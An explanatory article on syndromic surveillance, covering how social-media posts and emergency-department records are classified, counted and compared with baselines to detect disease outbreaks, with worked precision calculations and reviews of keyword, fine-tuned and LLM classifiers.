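# Detecting disease outbreaks from social-media posts and emergency-department notes: validity, location and privacy

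## How can posts and hospital notes reveal an outbreak?

Syndromic surveillance means watching for disease outbreaks by tracking symptoms and complaints before a laboratory has confirmed any diagnosis. Health agencies in many countries do this every day with emergency-department records, and since about 2010 researchers have tried to do the same with public social-media posts. People write both kinds of text for other reasons. A nurse types "fever, cough" so that the doctor knows who is waiting, and someone with a sore throat complains about it online. Software sorts thousands or millions of these texts, counts the ones that seem to describe illness, and flags the places and weeks with unusually high counts.

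### Why official counts arrive late

The *Foodborne Outbreak Investigation Timeline*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives an example of how long it takes to recognise a food-poisoning outbreak. Someone eats contaminated food on day 1, feels ill on day 3 and sees a doctor on day 5. The clinical laboratory has a result on day 9, then ships the bacteria to a public health laboratory for genetic sequencing. CDC scientists can't match this patient to others and recognise an outbreak until about day 23. The delay is usually three to four weeks.

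Influenza figures come faster, because agencies do not wait for a test on every patient. They count influenza-like illness (ILI), meaning fever with a cough or sore throat, at a network of clinics. Even so, *Detecting influenza outbreaks by analyzing Twitter messages* (Culotta, 2010) reports that the American figures ran one to two weeks late, and *Real-Time Influenza Surveillance Using DeepSeek-Augmented BERT Classification on Chinese Social Media* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same delay for reporting hospitals in China. Some of the delay is paperwork. The review *Syndromic Surveillance* explains that, for notifiable diseases, staff must check each record against a case definition, validate it, transmit it and curate it by hand before anyone can analyse the total. The official count also understates how much illness there is, because it misses people who never see a doctor.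 *Social media- and internet-based disease surveillance for public health* (Aiello, Renson and Zivich, 2020) gives this as an argument for digital sources.

In the food-poisoning example, a post could give a signal on day 3 and an emergency-department record on day 5. These early signals are vague, because fever and cough fit many diseases. In *Establishing and validating syndromic surveillance of gastrointestinal infections*, Baum, Dörre and colleagues (2025) see some advantage in a loose definition, which may catch an event that nobody thought to define in advance. No agency treats syndromic surveillance as a substitute for confirmed cases. The Virginia Department of Health's *About Syndromic Surveillance* states that it does not replace the disease reporting that state law requires.

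### The raw material

Here is an invented post: "day 3 of this fever, throat like sandpaper, now the little one's coughing too. not going in tomorrow." It comes with an account name, a timestamp (Tuesday 13 January 2026, 22:47) and perhaps a location. The location might be a geotag, which the phone attached or the user chose, or the word "Leeds", which the user typed into a profile years ago. The post includes no age or test result, and researchers cannot ask the user a follow-up question.

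An invented emergency-department record for a similar patient contains more information. The chief complaint is "FEVER COUGH X3D". *Utility of a near real-time emergency department syndromic surveillance system* describes the chief complaint as a short phrase that an admission clerk or triage nurse enters to say why the patient came. The clinical note is longer: "34F, 3 days fever to 39.2, dry cough, aches. Denies vomiting. Son off school with same." The record also has codes from the International Classification of Diseases, perhaps R50.9 for unspecified fever and, later, J11.1 for influenza without an identified virus. It includes the arrival time, the hospital, and the patient's age and sex.

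A health department usually receives less than this. CDC's *About NSSP*, which describes the US National Syndromic Surveillance Program, lists the chief complaint, diagnosis codes, patient characteristics and location, all without names, but not the clinical note. The note is also the hardest part for a computer to read. *Recent Progress in the Application of Natural Language Processing* (Martinez, Rozova and colleagues, 2026) mentions abbreviations, unfinished sentences and a vocabulary that keeps changing as difficulties.

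### From text to alarm

Systems differ, but most go through the same steps. One example is the system Chen and colleagues used to track influenza in Guangdong province through 44 weeks of posts on the Chinese platform Weibo. Another is ESSENCE, the software many US health departments use to monitor emergency visits. Burkom, Loschen and colleagues (2021) describe how it works in *Electronic Surveillance System for the Early Notification of Community-Based Epidemics (ESSENCE)*.

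The first step is to collect posts and hospital records. The Weibo team gathered 389,959 posts containing words from a list of flu terms, symptoms and drugs. Hospitals send their records automatically, and in the US program the data are ready for analysis within 24 hours of the visit. The Weibo team then removed duplicates, advertisements, news reports and posts from bot accounts, which left 99,158 posts, about a quarter. ESSENCE likewise deletes duplicate records and invalid characters.

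A classifier, a program that assigns each text to a category, then sorts the remaining texts by what they describe. Chen and colleagues used DeepSeek-Chat to label 2,500 posts. It is a large language model (LLM), a general text model that can do such a job from written instructions. They used those labels to train a smaller, cheaper classifier, which they ran on the whole set. It classified 29,779 posts, or 30%, as self-reports, in which people say that they or someone close to them are ill now. The rest was chatter, such as news, worry and jokes. ESSENCE sorts visits by weighted keywords, with rules for abbreviations and misspellings, so that "nausea" or "vomiting" puts a visit in the gastrointestinal group. The German system of Baum and colleagues accepts either a complaint (diarrhoea, nausea or vomiting) or a diagnosis code for intestinal infection.

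Each item needs a place as well as a category. A hospital visit comes with the hospital's location, while the Weibo team kept locations only at the province level. The system then counts the items, normally per day or per week, and divides by a total so that a rise in overall volume is not mistaken for a rise in illness. The choice of total matters. The Weibo index is the number of self-reports per thousand collected posts, all of which had already matched a flu-related keyword, so it would not change if self-reports and other flu-related posts doubled together.

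ESSENCE decides whether a count is unusual by comparing it with a baseline, the level expected without an outbreak. It tests only for high counts, because a low one more often results from a closed clinic or a system fault. When a count passes the threshold, the software raises an alert, and staff might then read the underlying records, telephone the hospital and ask for laboratory tests. Burkom and colleagues stress that an alert only directs scarce staff to something worth checking, and they report that successful users "do not base public health responses solely on algorithm alerts".

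Every step has its own way of failing:

| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Collect | A hospital or platform stops sending data, and the drop looks like good health. |
| Filter | The keyword list misses slang and misspellings, and no later step can recover those posts. |
| Classify | "Bieber fever" counts as fever, and "denies vomiting" as vomiting. |
| Locate | The author fell ill on a trip, or has moved since filling in the profile. |
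| Count | One person posts five times about the same cold. |
| Compare | A slow outbreak seeps into the baseline and starts to look normal. |
| Raise an alarm | With hundreds of symptom groups, ages and regions under test, some cross the line by chance. |
| Investigate | Nobody has time, or staff have stopped believing the alarms. |

### Measuring accuracy when illness is rare

The usual accuracy figures for the classifying step mislead when the thing sought is rare. *Automatic detection of tweets reporting cases of influenza like illnesses in Australia* (Zuccon, Khanna and colleagues, 2015) draws on 13.5 million tweets sent from the state of Victoria during the 2011 flu season. Only about 0.1 to 0.2% of them reported influenza. That share is the base rate, or how common the thing sought is among everything examined.

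Suppose 0.15% of tweets are true reports, so a million tweets contain 1,500 of them. Suppose also that a classifier seems very accurate: it flags 87% of the true reports (its recall) and correctly ignores 99% of the other tweets (its specificity).

| Per million tweets | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report influenza | 1,305 | 195 | 1,500 |
| Do not | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |

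Precision is the share of flagged items that are correct. Here it is 1,305 out of 11,290, or about 12%. One per cent of a huge number of irrelevant tweets swamps 87% of a small number of relevant ones. In general:

precision = (recall × base rate) / [recall × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Systems filter by keyword first because, by the same formula, a higher base rate gives higher precision. Zuccon and colleagues kept tweets with words such as "flu" or "cough" and dropped those with phrases such as "sick of", which left 0.75% of the original stream. Volunteers read about 10,500 of these and judged 78% unrelated to influenza-like illness, so the base rate rose to roughly 22%. At that rate the imaginary classifier would reach a precision of 96% if it kept its 99% specificity. It probably would not, because the irrelevant tweets that pass a keyword filter are the ones that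 most resemble real reports of illness. The study's best-scoring classifier wrongly flagged 279 of 1,164 unrelated tweets in testing, a specificity of 76%.

A precision figure therefore means little unless we know what share of the test messages were genuine. Culotta reported 92.8% precision and 88.1% recall on 206 keyword-matched messages, but 160 of those were genuine, so a program that flagged every message would have had 78% precision.

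Correlation measures how closely two series rise and fall together. Researchers write it as r, which runs from −1 (they move in exactly opposite ways) to 1 (they move in step). Suppose that in the example above true reports triple, to 4,500 per million. The classifier now flags 13,870 tweets, up 23%. If nothing else changes from week to week, the flagged count will correlate perfectly with real illness, even though most of the flagged tweets are false positives. But the count would rise by the same 23% with no increase in illness if specificity slipped from 99% to about 98.7%, as it might in a week when vaccines were in the news. Culotta found that the phrase "flu shot" correlated at more than 0.9 with official influenza rates, but still judged it a bad term to monitor because a vaccine announcement alone could make it spike.

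### From faxed complaints to language models

Fear of biological attack was a major reason hospital surveillance began. ESSENCE grew from two projects, one military and one at Johns Hopkins University, whose teams began working together because they worried about bioterrorism around 1 January 2000. *Emergency department syndromic surveillance systems* (Hughes, Edeghere and colleagues, 2020) traces the earliest emergency-department systems to the United States in 1999. After the attacks of September 2001 the field expanded quickly, and CDC started its national system, BioSense, in November 2003, according to *Biosurveillance*.

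*Evaluation of natural language processing from emergency department computerized medical records* describes an early scheme in Virginia, in which seven emergency departments faxed patients' chief complaints to the health department every day. Staff sorted them by hand into seven syndromes, such as fever or rash. The scheme showed the start of a flu epidemic before the routine network did. *Summary of data reported to CDC's national automated biosurveillance system, 2008* reports that 83% of the US health departments that answered a survey had such a system by 2007–2008. Hughes and colleagues found 115 emergency-department systems in 15 countries and territories in the literature up to 2017. Organisers had set some up for a sporting event, and governments had built others after the SARS outbreak or a heatwave.

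Researchers turned to social media later, while Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from search queries, was still running. Culotta's 2010 study used more than 570 million Twitter messages. The share containing the word "flu" had a correlation of 0.84 with official rates, and adding a handful of other terms raised this to 0.95. But many messages that mention influenza don't report an illness. *Computational Socioeconomics* (2019) summarises work by Aramaki and colleagues, who found that 42% of tweets with the word "influenza" did not refer to an actual case. They trained a classifier to identify the tweets that did and reported a correlation of 0.89. Health agencies were hardly involved in this kind of work. In *Using Social Media for Actionable Disease Surveillance and Outbreak Management*, Charles-Smith, Reynolds and colleagues reviewed 33 surveillance studies published up to February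 2013. All 33 were exploratory, and 27 used Twitter as their main source. The reviewers found that social media was little used in practice.

The software that reads the text has changed the most since then. Martinez and colleagues describe a progression from dictionaries and hand-written rules, through models based on word frequencies, to LLMs. *Large Language Model Symptom Identification From Clinical Text* (McMurry, Phelan and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 identified respiratory symptoms in emergency notes with an F1 score, a single figure that balances precision and recall, of 91.4%, against 45.1% for diagnosis codes. The researchers had picked the notes so that each symptom appeared often, which makes this another high-base-rate test.

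As of 2026, monitoring hospital data is more routine than monitoring social-media posts. About 85% of US emergency departments send data to the national program, and CDC's *Public Health Data Strategy Milestones for 2026* set a target of 86%. The Florida Department of Health (2026) reports that 219 of the state's 220 emergency rooms participate, with a chief complaint recorded for 99% of visits and a discharge diagnosis for 94%. The state credits the system with finding more than 2,200 cases of reportable disease in 2025, a more modest task than detecting an epidemic and probably one where success is easier to prove. England runs six national feeds, with sources ranging from telephone advice lines to ambulance calls. Smith, Jones and colleagues (2025), from the team that runs them, consider the feeds useful for detecting a general rise in vomiting that suggests norovirus, but unlikely to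 add much in a small local outbreak (*The Development and Growth of the English National Real-Time Syndromic Surveillance Program*). AI models that read whole patient records are in routine use in at least one country, China, whose monitoring software runs in more than 50,000 medical institutions, according to 刘 (2026) in *如何更早发现不明原因肺炎？*.

LLMs that read clinical notes for surveillance are mostly still at the research stage. McMurry and colleagues used past records and left real-time national use for future work. Social-media posts are even further from routine use. Some ESSENCE users have run social-media data through the system in separate projects, as others have with orange-juice sales and fantasy sports data. Chen and colleagues tested their system on one season of data from one province. They call it a proof of concept and want several more seasons of testing before any agency relies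 on it.

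## Can a classifier tell a sick person's post from talk about sickness?

Early Twitter studies mostly separated messages about flu from messages about other things. Lamb, Paul and Dredze (2013) pointed out in *Separating Fact from Fear* that this is the wrong distinction, because a message about flu isn't always evidence that somebody is ill. They gave the example of two tweets that express worry about flu. The writer of the first is worried about a friend's son who has the flu, while the writer of the second is "starting to get worried about swine flu" but is apparently well.

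In one labelled collection of 11,990 flu tweets, 53% reported an infection and 47% showed only awareness of the disease. The search for these tweets included words such as "worried" and "scared" along with "flu", so awareness may make up a smaller share of ordinary flu talk. Counting both kinds of tweet together can distort estimates of infection because they don't rise and fall together. On 11 June 2009, when the World Health Organization declared swine flu a pandemic, awareness tweets rose by 282% and infection tweets by 53%. Even the rise in infection tweets was too large for one day of real spread. Some of it was probably misclassified worry, and some may have come from sick people who would not otherwise have mentioned their illness.

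### The hard cases

The invented posts below all contain a word that a flu monitor might search for.

| Post | What makes it hard |
|---|---|
| "this queue is giving me a fever" | Figurative use |
| "half my boss's team is down with flu" | Other people's illness, at some distance |
| "had the worst flu of my life in March" | Past illness |
| "cough finally gone!!" | Recent illness, now over |
| "if I get on that train I'll have flu by Friday" | Hypothetical illness |
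| "everyone's coughing, is it going round again?" | Worry, though possibly a sign of real illness nearby |
| "day 1 of man flu. tell my wife I loved her" | A joke by someone who probably is ill |
| "Fever? Sore throat? 20% off home test kits" | Advertisement |
| "Flu cases rise in Leeds", from 40 accounts in one minute | News, repeated by bots |

Bots and copies are the easiest to remove, because software can spot identical text without understanding it. In *Twitter mining using semi-supervised classification for relevance filtering in syndromic surveillance*, Edo-Osagie, Smith and colleagues (2019) collected 10.7 million tweets with words related to asthma and breathing trouble. Removing retweets, other duplicates, bots, news and tweets from outside the UK left 127,145. The remaining posts still needed reading. In a sample of 3,500, only 23% came from or described someone with symptoms.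 "Having an asthma attack atm" counted, but a question about whether exercise makes asthma worse did not.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a self-report. In the Weibo influenza study, Chen and colleagues included posts about the author or an immediate family member. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Infectious Disease Surveillance*, collected COVID-19 tweets and excluded any that described a friend's or relative's infection. The labelling rules for MedWeb, a public collection of tweet-like messages, count posts about anyone near the author if the symptom occurred within the past 24 hours. They also count "I think I have fever. Is this real?" because the symptom is possible. A post about the author's feverish child can therefore count under two of these three schemes, so accuracy figures from different studies don't measure quite the same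 thing.

The strictest definition may not be the best one. When Lamb and colleagues narrowed their infection tweets to those about the author's own infection, the correlation with official flu figures for the 2011–12 season fell from 0.80 to 0.67, for reasons they could not explain. The narrower definition may have missed cases among small children, who get a lot of flu and do not tweet but whose parents post about them.

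People often struggle to apply these definitions. Lamb and colleagues paid online workers to label tweets and discarded the work of anyone who scored below 80% on test items. This left a fifth of the tweets without labels, and the researchers changed the labels on 13.5% of the rest by hand. The asthma team's labellers did better, reaching a kappa of 0.906, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

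### Word lists, trained classifiers and prompted models

A keyword rule counts a post if it contains certain words and lacks others. For comparison, Chen and colleagues used a rule that looked for terms such as "fever", "sore throat" or "influenza A" and excluded posts with phrases like "experts stated". Such a rule takes almost no computing power to run, and anyone can see why it counted a given post. But it cannot identify who had the fever or when.

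To train a classifier, people label a few thousand posts, and the software learns which features go with which label. Lamb and colleagues supplied features by hand, including lists of words for fear and for family members, and patterns that separate "getting a serious case of the flu" from "getting a flu shot". Later systems mostly use fine-tuning, which takes a language model such as BERT, already trained on a large body of general text, and adjusts it with the labelled posts.

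A prompted LLM classifies posts using a written definition, so it doesn't need labeled posts for training, but someone still has to label some posts to check its accuracy.

The accuracy figures for trained classifiers look high, partly because self-reports are uncommon. Xie and colleagues had annotators label 115,214 COVID-19 tweets, of which 12% were self-reports, so a program that rejected every tweet would be right 88% of the time. Naive Bayes, a simple method based on word counts, did worse than that, at 86.9%. A support vector machine, an older technique that needs little computing power, reached 93.6%. The best of six fine-tuned language models reached 94.8%, about one percentage point higher, but needed much more computing power.

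Accuracy can also hide the most important difference between classifiers, which is how many genuine reports each one keeps. Two of the classifiers that Edo-Osagie and colleagues built were both 95.5% accurate, but one kept more of the genuine tweets. That one had also been trained on additional tweets that it had itself labelled with high confidence. For a rare condition, missing a true report may be worse than including a false one.

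In their study, some useful clues also became less reliable over time. In the tweets from autumn 2015, 75% of those with a sad, angry or otherwise negative emoji were genuine, against 22% of those without one. In the 2017 tweets, the gap had shrunk to 41% against 30%. Tweets with a laughing emoji or "lol" were slightly more likely than others to be genuine in 2015, but less than half as likely in 2017. A classifier that relied on the 2015 patterns would have misclassified later tweets.

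How much LLMs improve on word lists seems to depend on how ambiguous the words are. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) tested four LLMs on drug slang, a different subject but a similar problem. "Smack" can mean heroin, but only 28 of 5,895 tweets containing it were about opioids. Flagging every tweet that contains the word is therefore wrong more than 99% of the time. This method had an F1 score of 0.009, while the LLMs scored between 0.54 and 0.86.

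Carpenter and colleagues also ran the models on tweets selected without keywords. The LLMs found 69% to 97% of the relevant tweets in the labelled sample, while six published word lists found 5% to 39%. Several lists were more precise than the LLMs, and one produced no false positives but missed most of the relevant tweets. In a last test, the researchers replaced the slang with names of Pokémon characters to imitate terms new to the models. The LLMs still identified 59% of the opioid tweets on average, with very few false positives. This is encouraging because an outbreak of an unfamiliar disease might also bring new vocabulary.

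An LLM's advantage over a keyword filter can disappear when the words are less ambiguous. *A Bayesian latent class analysis approach for assessing the accuracy* compared the two on 443 Canadian tweets about public-health measures such as masks and distancing. They had similar sensitivity and specificity on every topic except vaccination, where the LLM caught more. But recognising that a tweet is about masks is easier than working out whether its author has a fever.

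Restaurant reviews are another fairly easy setting, since customers who blame the food for making them ill usually say so clearly. In *Review GIDE* (2025), a UK study of gastrointestinal illness in such reviews, prompted LLMs scored above 90% F1 on all three tasks, which included detecting the illness and extracting the name of the food. They beat smaller fine-tuned models.

### Last week's fever

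A high test score can badly overstate how well a classifier handles timing and recovery. Van Supranes, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Learning Framework for Detecting Common Symptoms in Social Media Text*, fine-tuned a standard model on 1,920 MedWeb messages to recognise eight illnesses and symptoms. Its average F1 on the usual test messages was 0.871. They then built pairs of posts that differ in one respect, such as a fever that began this morning and a fever last week, and counted a pair as correct only if the classifier judged both posts correctly.

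The classifier succeeded on 6% of the timing pairs, 8% of the recovery pairs and 13% of the pairs that set a hypothetical illness against a suspected one. Random guessing would get both posts in a pair right about 25% of the time. The much lower scores mean that the classifier usually gave both posts the same label. In effect, it had learned to spot symptom words, and the ordinary test contained too few difficult cases to reveal this.

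GPT-4.1, given only written instructions, got 95% of the timing pairs and 96% of the recovery pairs right. But on the ordinary test it scored 0.776, well below the fine-tuned model, and its F1 for influenza was under 0.50. Perhaps the MedWeb labellers followed conventions that a model learns more easily from examples than from a description.

Van Supranes and colleagues tried a dozen methods on 200 posts from two other collections. Methods that did well on the pairs tended to do well on these posts too (a rank correlation of 0.81), but scores on the ordinary test had almost no correlation with performance on them (−0.04). GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 0.910, compared with 0.797 for the standard fine-tuned model. These results call for caution because another OpenAI model, GPT-5, wrote the pairs, which may have made them easier for GPT-4.1, and because the researchers edited some of the outside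 posts to make the timing clearer.

They also found a fairly easy fix. GPT-4.1 rewrote training messages by changing the symptom and another detail, such as the time, so that "I have a terrible cough" became "I had a terrible fever this morning". The smaller model then learned to predict timing, recovery and certainty alongside the symptom. With 2,000 of these extra messages, it got 91% of the timing pairs right and did no worse on the ordinary test, so its original failure was largely due to its training data.

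### The Weibo influenza study

Chen and colleagues also trained a small model, a Chinese version of BERT, on the 2,500 posts that a large model, DeepSeek-Chat, had labelled. The small model then classified 70% of the filtered posts as noise.

The instructions to DeepSeek had three steps. It was to look for evidence of influenza-like illness, then check for exclusions, and label a post as a self-report only if it found evidence and no exclusion. A diagnosis, a positive test, an antiviral drug or a fever was enough evidence, and so were certain combinations of symptoms. Five things ruled a post out:

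- the sick person was neither the author nor immediate family;
- the illness was not a current one;
- the symptom word was figurative, as in "so handsome it gives me a fever";
- the post contained only news, worry, vaccination or stockpiling of medicine;
- the cause was clearly something else, such as COVID-19 or an ordinary cold.

The study counted anyone who said they currently had a fever, whatever virus they had. The last exclusion only helps when the people posting know what is wrong with them, and many won't.

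Two people with a health background labelled 200 of the 2,500 posts without seeing DeepSeek's labels, then resolved their disagreements. DeepSeek's labels matched theirs on 91.5% of the 200 posts. It wrongly accepted 12 posts and missed 5 of the 58 genuine ones. The team had adjusted the instructions using these same 200 posts, so agreement on other posts is probably somewhat lower.

The small model's test came from 375 later posts, dated 23 November to 14 December 2025. It was right on 85.1% of them, against 64.5% for the keyword rule. The researchers also sorted the test posts by type, by hand:

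| Type of post | Posts | Keyword rule right | Small model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine illness report | 125 | 82 | 104 |
| General observation | 124 | 76 | 101 |
| Other | 45 | 34 | 45 |
| Advertisement or irrelevant | 40 | 28 | 40 |
| "Sentiment mismatch" | 16 | 12 | 13 |
| Sarcasm or joke | 14 | 7 | 10 |
| Health anxiety | 11 | 3 | 6 |
| All | 375 | 242 | 319 |

The model made no mistakes on advertisements. It did worst on posts from anxious people, classifying only 6 of 11 correctly, which is unfortunate because frightening news stories make people anxious. It found 37 illness reports that the keyword rule missed, but missed 15 that the rule caught.

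"Right" here means agreement with DeepSeek, whose labels the small model learned to copy. Some of those labels were wrong. DeepSeek marked 139 of the 375 posts as illness reports, whereas the people who sorted the posts by type put only 125 in that category. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the small model would agree with human readers on about 79% of posts, but this is a rough estimate and nobody has measured the real figure.

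### A better classifier, much the same index

Chen and colleagues turned the results into a weekly index and compared its weekly changes with those in the official ILI percentage for Guangdong. The correlation was 0.523 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.71), compared with 0.481 (0.22 to 0.68) for an index built with the keyword rule. The intervals overlap almost completely, so the improvement in the index could easily be due to chance, despite a gain of 20 percentage points in accuracy.

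This can happen because steady false positives do not lower a correlation. Better classification raises it only to the extent that the errors vary from week to week. Training a classifier does not guarantee an improvement. A simpler classifier based on word frequencies, trained on the same DeepSeek labels, produced an index with a correlation of just 0.185, well below that of the untrained keyword rule.

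The Weibo index began its steep rise in week 44 and peaked in week 48, each a week before the official figures. The authors interpret this as a consistent one-week lead, but the evidence is one rise and one peak from a single season, and the correlation was strongest with no lag. They also located the rise after smoothing the data over seven-week windows, which normally include the three weeks after the one in question, so someone watching in week 44 would not have had all the data used to identify it.

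The paper acknowledges its other limits, including its use of a single province and platform. All the test posts come from the winter surge, when 37% were positive, compared with 25% in the training posts, so the accuracy in a quiet month is unknown. The labelling can't be repeated exactly because DeepSeek has since switched the service name to other models, and it plans to retire the name.

### When chatter triples

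The error table can be used to estimate how a burst of news would affect such an index. The small model recognised 104 of 125 genuine reports (83%) and wrongly counted 35 of the 250 other posts (14%). Suppose that in an ordinary week the keyword search collects 300 genuine reports and 700 other posts. The model would count about 250 of the genuine reports and 98 of the other posts, 348 in all. If a celebrity were then hospitalised with flu and the other posts tripled to 2,100, the model would count about 294 of them. The total would rise by 56%, to about 544, with no change in the number of sick people.

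| | Ordinary week | Chatter triples | Chatter triples and illness doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine reports | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Chatter | 700 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Posts counted as illness | 348 | 544 | 793 |
| Counted posts as a share of all collected | 35% | 23% | 29% |

The raw count rises by 56% with nobody newly ill. Chen and colleagues, however, divided by the number of collected posts, and by that measure illness appears to fall in the same week, from 35% to 23%. The type of error depends on the choice of denominator. The last column is worrying for an agency that relies on the share, because the share falls even though illness has doubled.

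Even a perfect classifier would not solve this, because the denominator consists largely of flu talk. It would count exactly 300 posts in each of the first two weeks, and the share would drop from 30% to 12.5%. Dividing by all posts on the platform, or by the number of active users, would avoid that problem, but then the extra false positives would raise the index again.

If the error rates are known, it is possible to correct the count:

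genuine reports ≈ (posts counted − 0.14 × posts collected) / (0.83 − 0.14)

This formula correctly gives 300 for the week of tripled chatter, but it assumes that the new chatter is as easy to recognise as the old. Suppose all 1,400 extra posts come from anxious people, and the model wrongly counts 5 in every 11 of them, as the error table suggests. It would then count 984 posts, and the formula would estimate about 940 genuine reports when there are still 300. Eleven posts are far too few to estimate that error rate reliably, so a team planning to use such an index would benefit from labelling several hundred anxious posts before the next scare.

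Xie and colleagues' count of COVID-19 self-reports has two sharp peaks, on 2 October and 21 November 2020. Donald Trump announced on 2 October that he had tested positive, and the classifier identified 1,495 self-reports that day. The researchers think his tweet prompted other people to mention their own infections. Most of the tweets behind the November peak were related to the US election results. Some of the posts in these peaks may have been chatter that the classifier counted by mistake. But if the researchers are right about October, many of the people posting had been infected, and the classifier was correct to count them. In that case, the count rose because people became more willing to post about their infections, and a more accurate classifier would not remove that effect.

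### Asking what kind of outbreak it is

Some researchers use classifiers to get more from a post than a yes or no. Deiner, Deiner and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Large Language Models to Classify Epidemiological Characteristics*, gave seven LLMs posts about conjunctivitis, or pink eye, and asked how likely each post was to describe an outbreak, how many people were affected, how severe the illness was and what had caused it. One post saying that a whole nursery has closed might reveal a small outbreak long before there are enough posts to detect it by counting.

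The first test used 1,152 synthetic posts, which a program assembled from stock phrases so that the right answers were known in advance. One begins "lotta peeps attedning The Yellowstone National Park seemt to have conjunctivitis". GPT-4's estimates of outbreak probability had a correlation of 0.73 with the preset values, and those of Mixtral 8x22b, an open-weight model, 0.77. The estimates were not reliable as literal probabilities, since GPT-4's calibration error was nearly 17 points. In a separate run, GPT-4's correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.63 when the post came before the questions instead of after them.

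The real posts had no correct labels to check against, so the team compared the other models' outputs with GPT-4's. They collected 370 posts from Twitter/X, 290 from forums and 956 from YouTube. On outbreak probability, Claude 3 Sonnet's correlation with GPT-4 was 0.93 for forum posts and 0.82 for Twitter/X. This shows that the models rated the posts similarly, but they could still make the same mistakes because they were trained on much of the same internet text.

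GPT-4 handled some of the hard cases well. It gave a probability of only 10% to a remark about someone spreading pink eye, because the author had marked it as a joke with "/j". It gave 90% to a forum user's post reacting to news of cases in Vietnam, India and Pakistan. That answer is defensible for a system that looks for outbreaks, but it would be a false positive for one that counts sick people, because the user was only passing on the news.

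The models had most trouble identifying the cause of illness. Two ophthalmologists read 90 of the posts and judged the cause each described, such as a viral or bacterial infection. Measured against their judgements, GPT-4's average sensitivity across the possible causes was 0.63 on synthetic posts, 0.47 on forum posts and 0.10 on Twitter/X posts, so the synthetic results overstated how well it could identify causes in real posts.

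The ophthalmologists didn't agree with each other very well either. Their agreement on severity was 0.38, where 1 is perfect, and their kappa on whether a case was infectious was 0.25. GPT-4 agreed with them more closely on severity, at 0.69, but without an examination or laboratory test, this doesn't show that GPT-4 was right. Doctors find it hard to tell viral from bacterial conjunctivitis even when they can examine the patient. A tweet saying "pink eye again, send help" probably doesn't contain enough information to identify the cause, however good the model is.

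## What can sentiment say about the spread of disease?

Some researchers measure the mood of posts instead of trying to identify who is ill. Sentiment analysis scores how positive or negative a text is, and emotion analysis labels it with a feeling such as fear or sadness. This approach gives researchers far more data. Even in flu season, only one or two tweets in a thousand report influenza, whereas "opinions and emotions are present in every tweet", said Svitlana Volkova, a data scientist at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, in a news release (PNNL, 2017). If mood changed reliably with illness, all those posts would be useful for detecting outbreaks.

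### How a post gets its score

The simplest sentiment tools use a word list. AFINN, for example, gives 2,477 words values from −5 to 5, and software combines the values of the listed words in a post. VADER, another popular word-list tool, also handles slang and emoji. A trained model learns from examples labelled by tone and can account for some context. A researcher can also ask an LLM to rate a post's tone.

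Here are four invented posts, scored by hand with a list of five words: "best" and "love" (+3 each), "positive" (+2), "negative" (−2) and "worried" (−3).

| Post | Score | Author's health |
|---|---|---|
| "39.2 and shivering but my sister brought soup. best sister, love her" | +6 | Ill |
| "tested positive this morning" | +2 | Infected |
| "finally negative" | −2 | Recovered |
| "so worried about this flu on the news" | −3 | Well |

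The two infected people get the highest scores. A trained model or an LLM would probably do better on the two test results, because it can use the words around "positive" and "negative". But it would still correctly rate the soup post as cheerful and the last one as anxious, because a better tool only measures the tone of the text more accurately.

Tests comparing these tools with human readings of posts about illness are hard to find. *Emergency Physician Twitter Use in the COVID-19 Pandemic as a Potential Predictor* (Margus, Brown and colleagues, 2021) used VADER and cited earlier work in which VADER outperformed human raters, but that work was not specific to health posts. Software often detects sarcasm poorly, if at all, according to *A Review of Social Media Data Utilization* (2023). Scores from more advanced models can also differ. In *Estimating time-series changes in social sentiment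 @Twitter in U.S. metropolises*, scores from BERT and GPT-3 had a correlation of 0.77, so each explains only about 60% of the variation in the other.

### Why mood and infection come apart

Illness has little effect on the average mood of a platform, even if everyone who is ill sounds miserable. If reports of flu rise from 0.15% to 0.45% of all tweets, and score 0.6 lower than other tweets on a scale from −1 to 1, the average falls by 0.0018. If a lost football final lowers the score of 2% of tweets by the same 0.6, the average falls by 0.012, nearly seven times as much.

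Collecting only posts about the disease excludes unrelated topics such as football, but many other things still affect the mood of the posts. Fear can rise because people nearby are ill, or because of news about an outbreak on another continent or an argument over masks. It can also fade while infections are still rising, as people get used to the danger or tired of it.

Fear also affects infections. Frightened people may stay at home or get vaccinated, so a surge of fear could come before a fall in cases. Even if the scores measured fear perfectly, the correlation between fear and later illness could therefore be positive in one month and negative in the next.

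Margus and colleagues studied 334,747 tweets posted by 3,463 American emergency physicians between January and December 2020. Average sentiment reached one low on 6 June, when race relations was the main topic, and another on 6 October, the day after Donald Trump left hospital following treatment for COVID-19. The number of tweets with terms such as "covid" or "pandemic" did rise and fall somewhat with hospital bed use by COVID-19 patients. The correlation was 0.47, slightly higher than the 0.41 for three pandemic topics that the researchers had extracted with a more elaborate method.

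### Mood against case counts

The largest study of mood and influenza-like illness (ILI) is Volkova and colleagues' *Uncovering the relationships between military community health and affects expressed* (2017). It compared the emotions and opinions in 171 million geotagged tweets from around 31 military sites with the rate of ILI visits to military health facilities. At most sites, sadness and neutral opinions rose with ILI, while fear, disgust, surprise and positive opinions fell.

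The fall in fear is odd if fear is supposed to be a warning sign. Seasonal changes may explain it, since flu comes in winter and many other things that affect mood also vary with the seasons. The correlations were positive at some sites and negative at others. Most emotions changed before clinic visits did, but how long before depended on the site and the emotion. With 31 sites, several emotions and a choice of time lags, some of these leads would appear by chance.

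The team also used emotions and opinions to estimate each site's current ILI rate. A follow-up, *Forecasting influenza-like illness dynamics for military populations using neural networks* (Volkova, Ayton and colleagues, 2017), found that individual words, hashtags and mentions of other users were among the most useful inputs. Across the 31 sites, estimates of the current week's ILI from past ILI figures had an average correlation of 0.84 with the true values. Estimates from tweets alone reached 0.80, and the combination reached 0.90. Tweets added information, but the words in them could include "flu" and "fever". The published comparison has no separate result for emotions, so it doesn't show that mood contributed anything.

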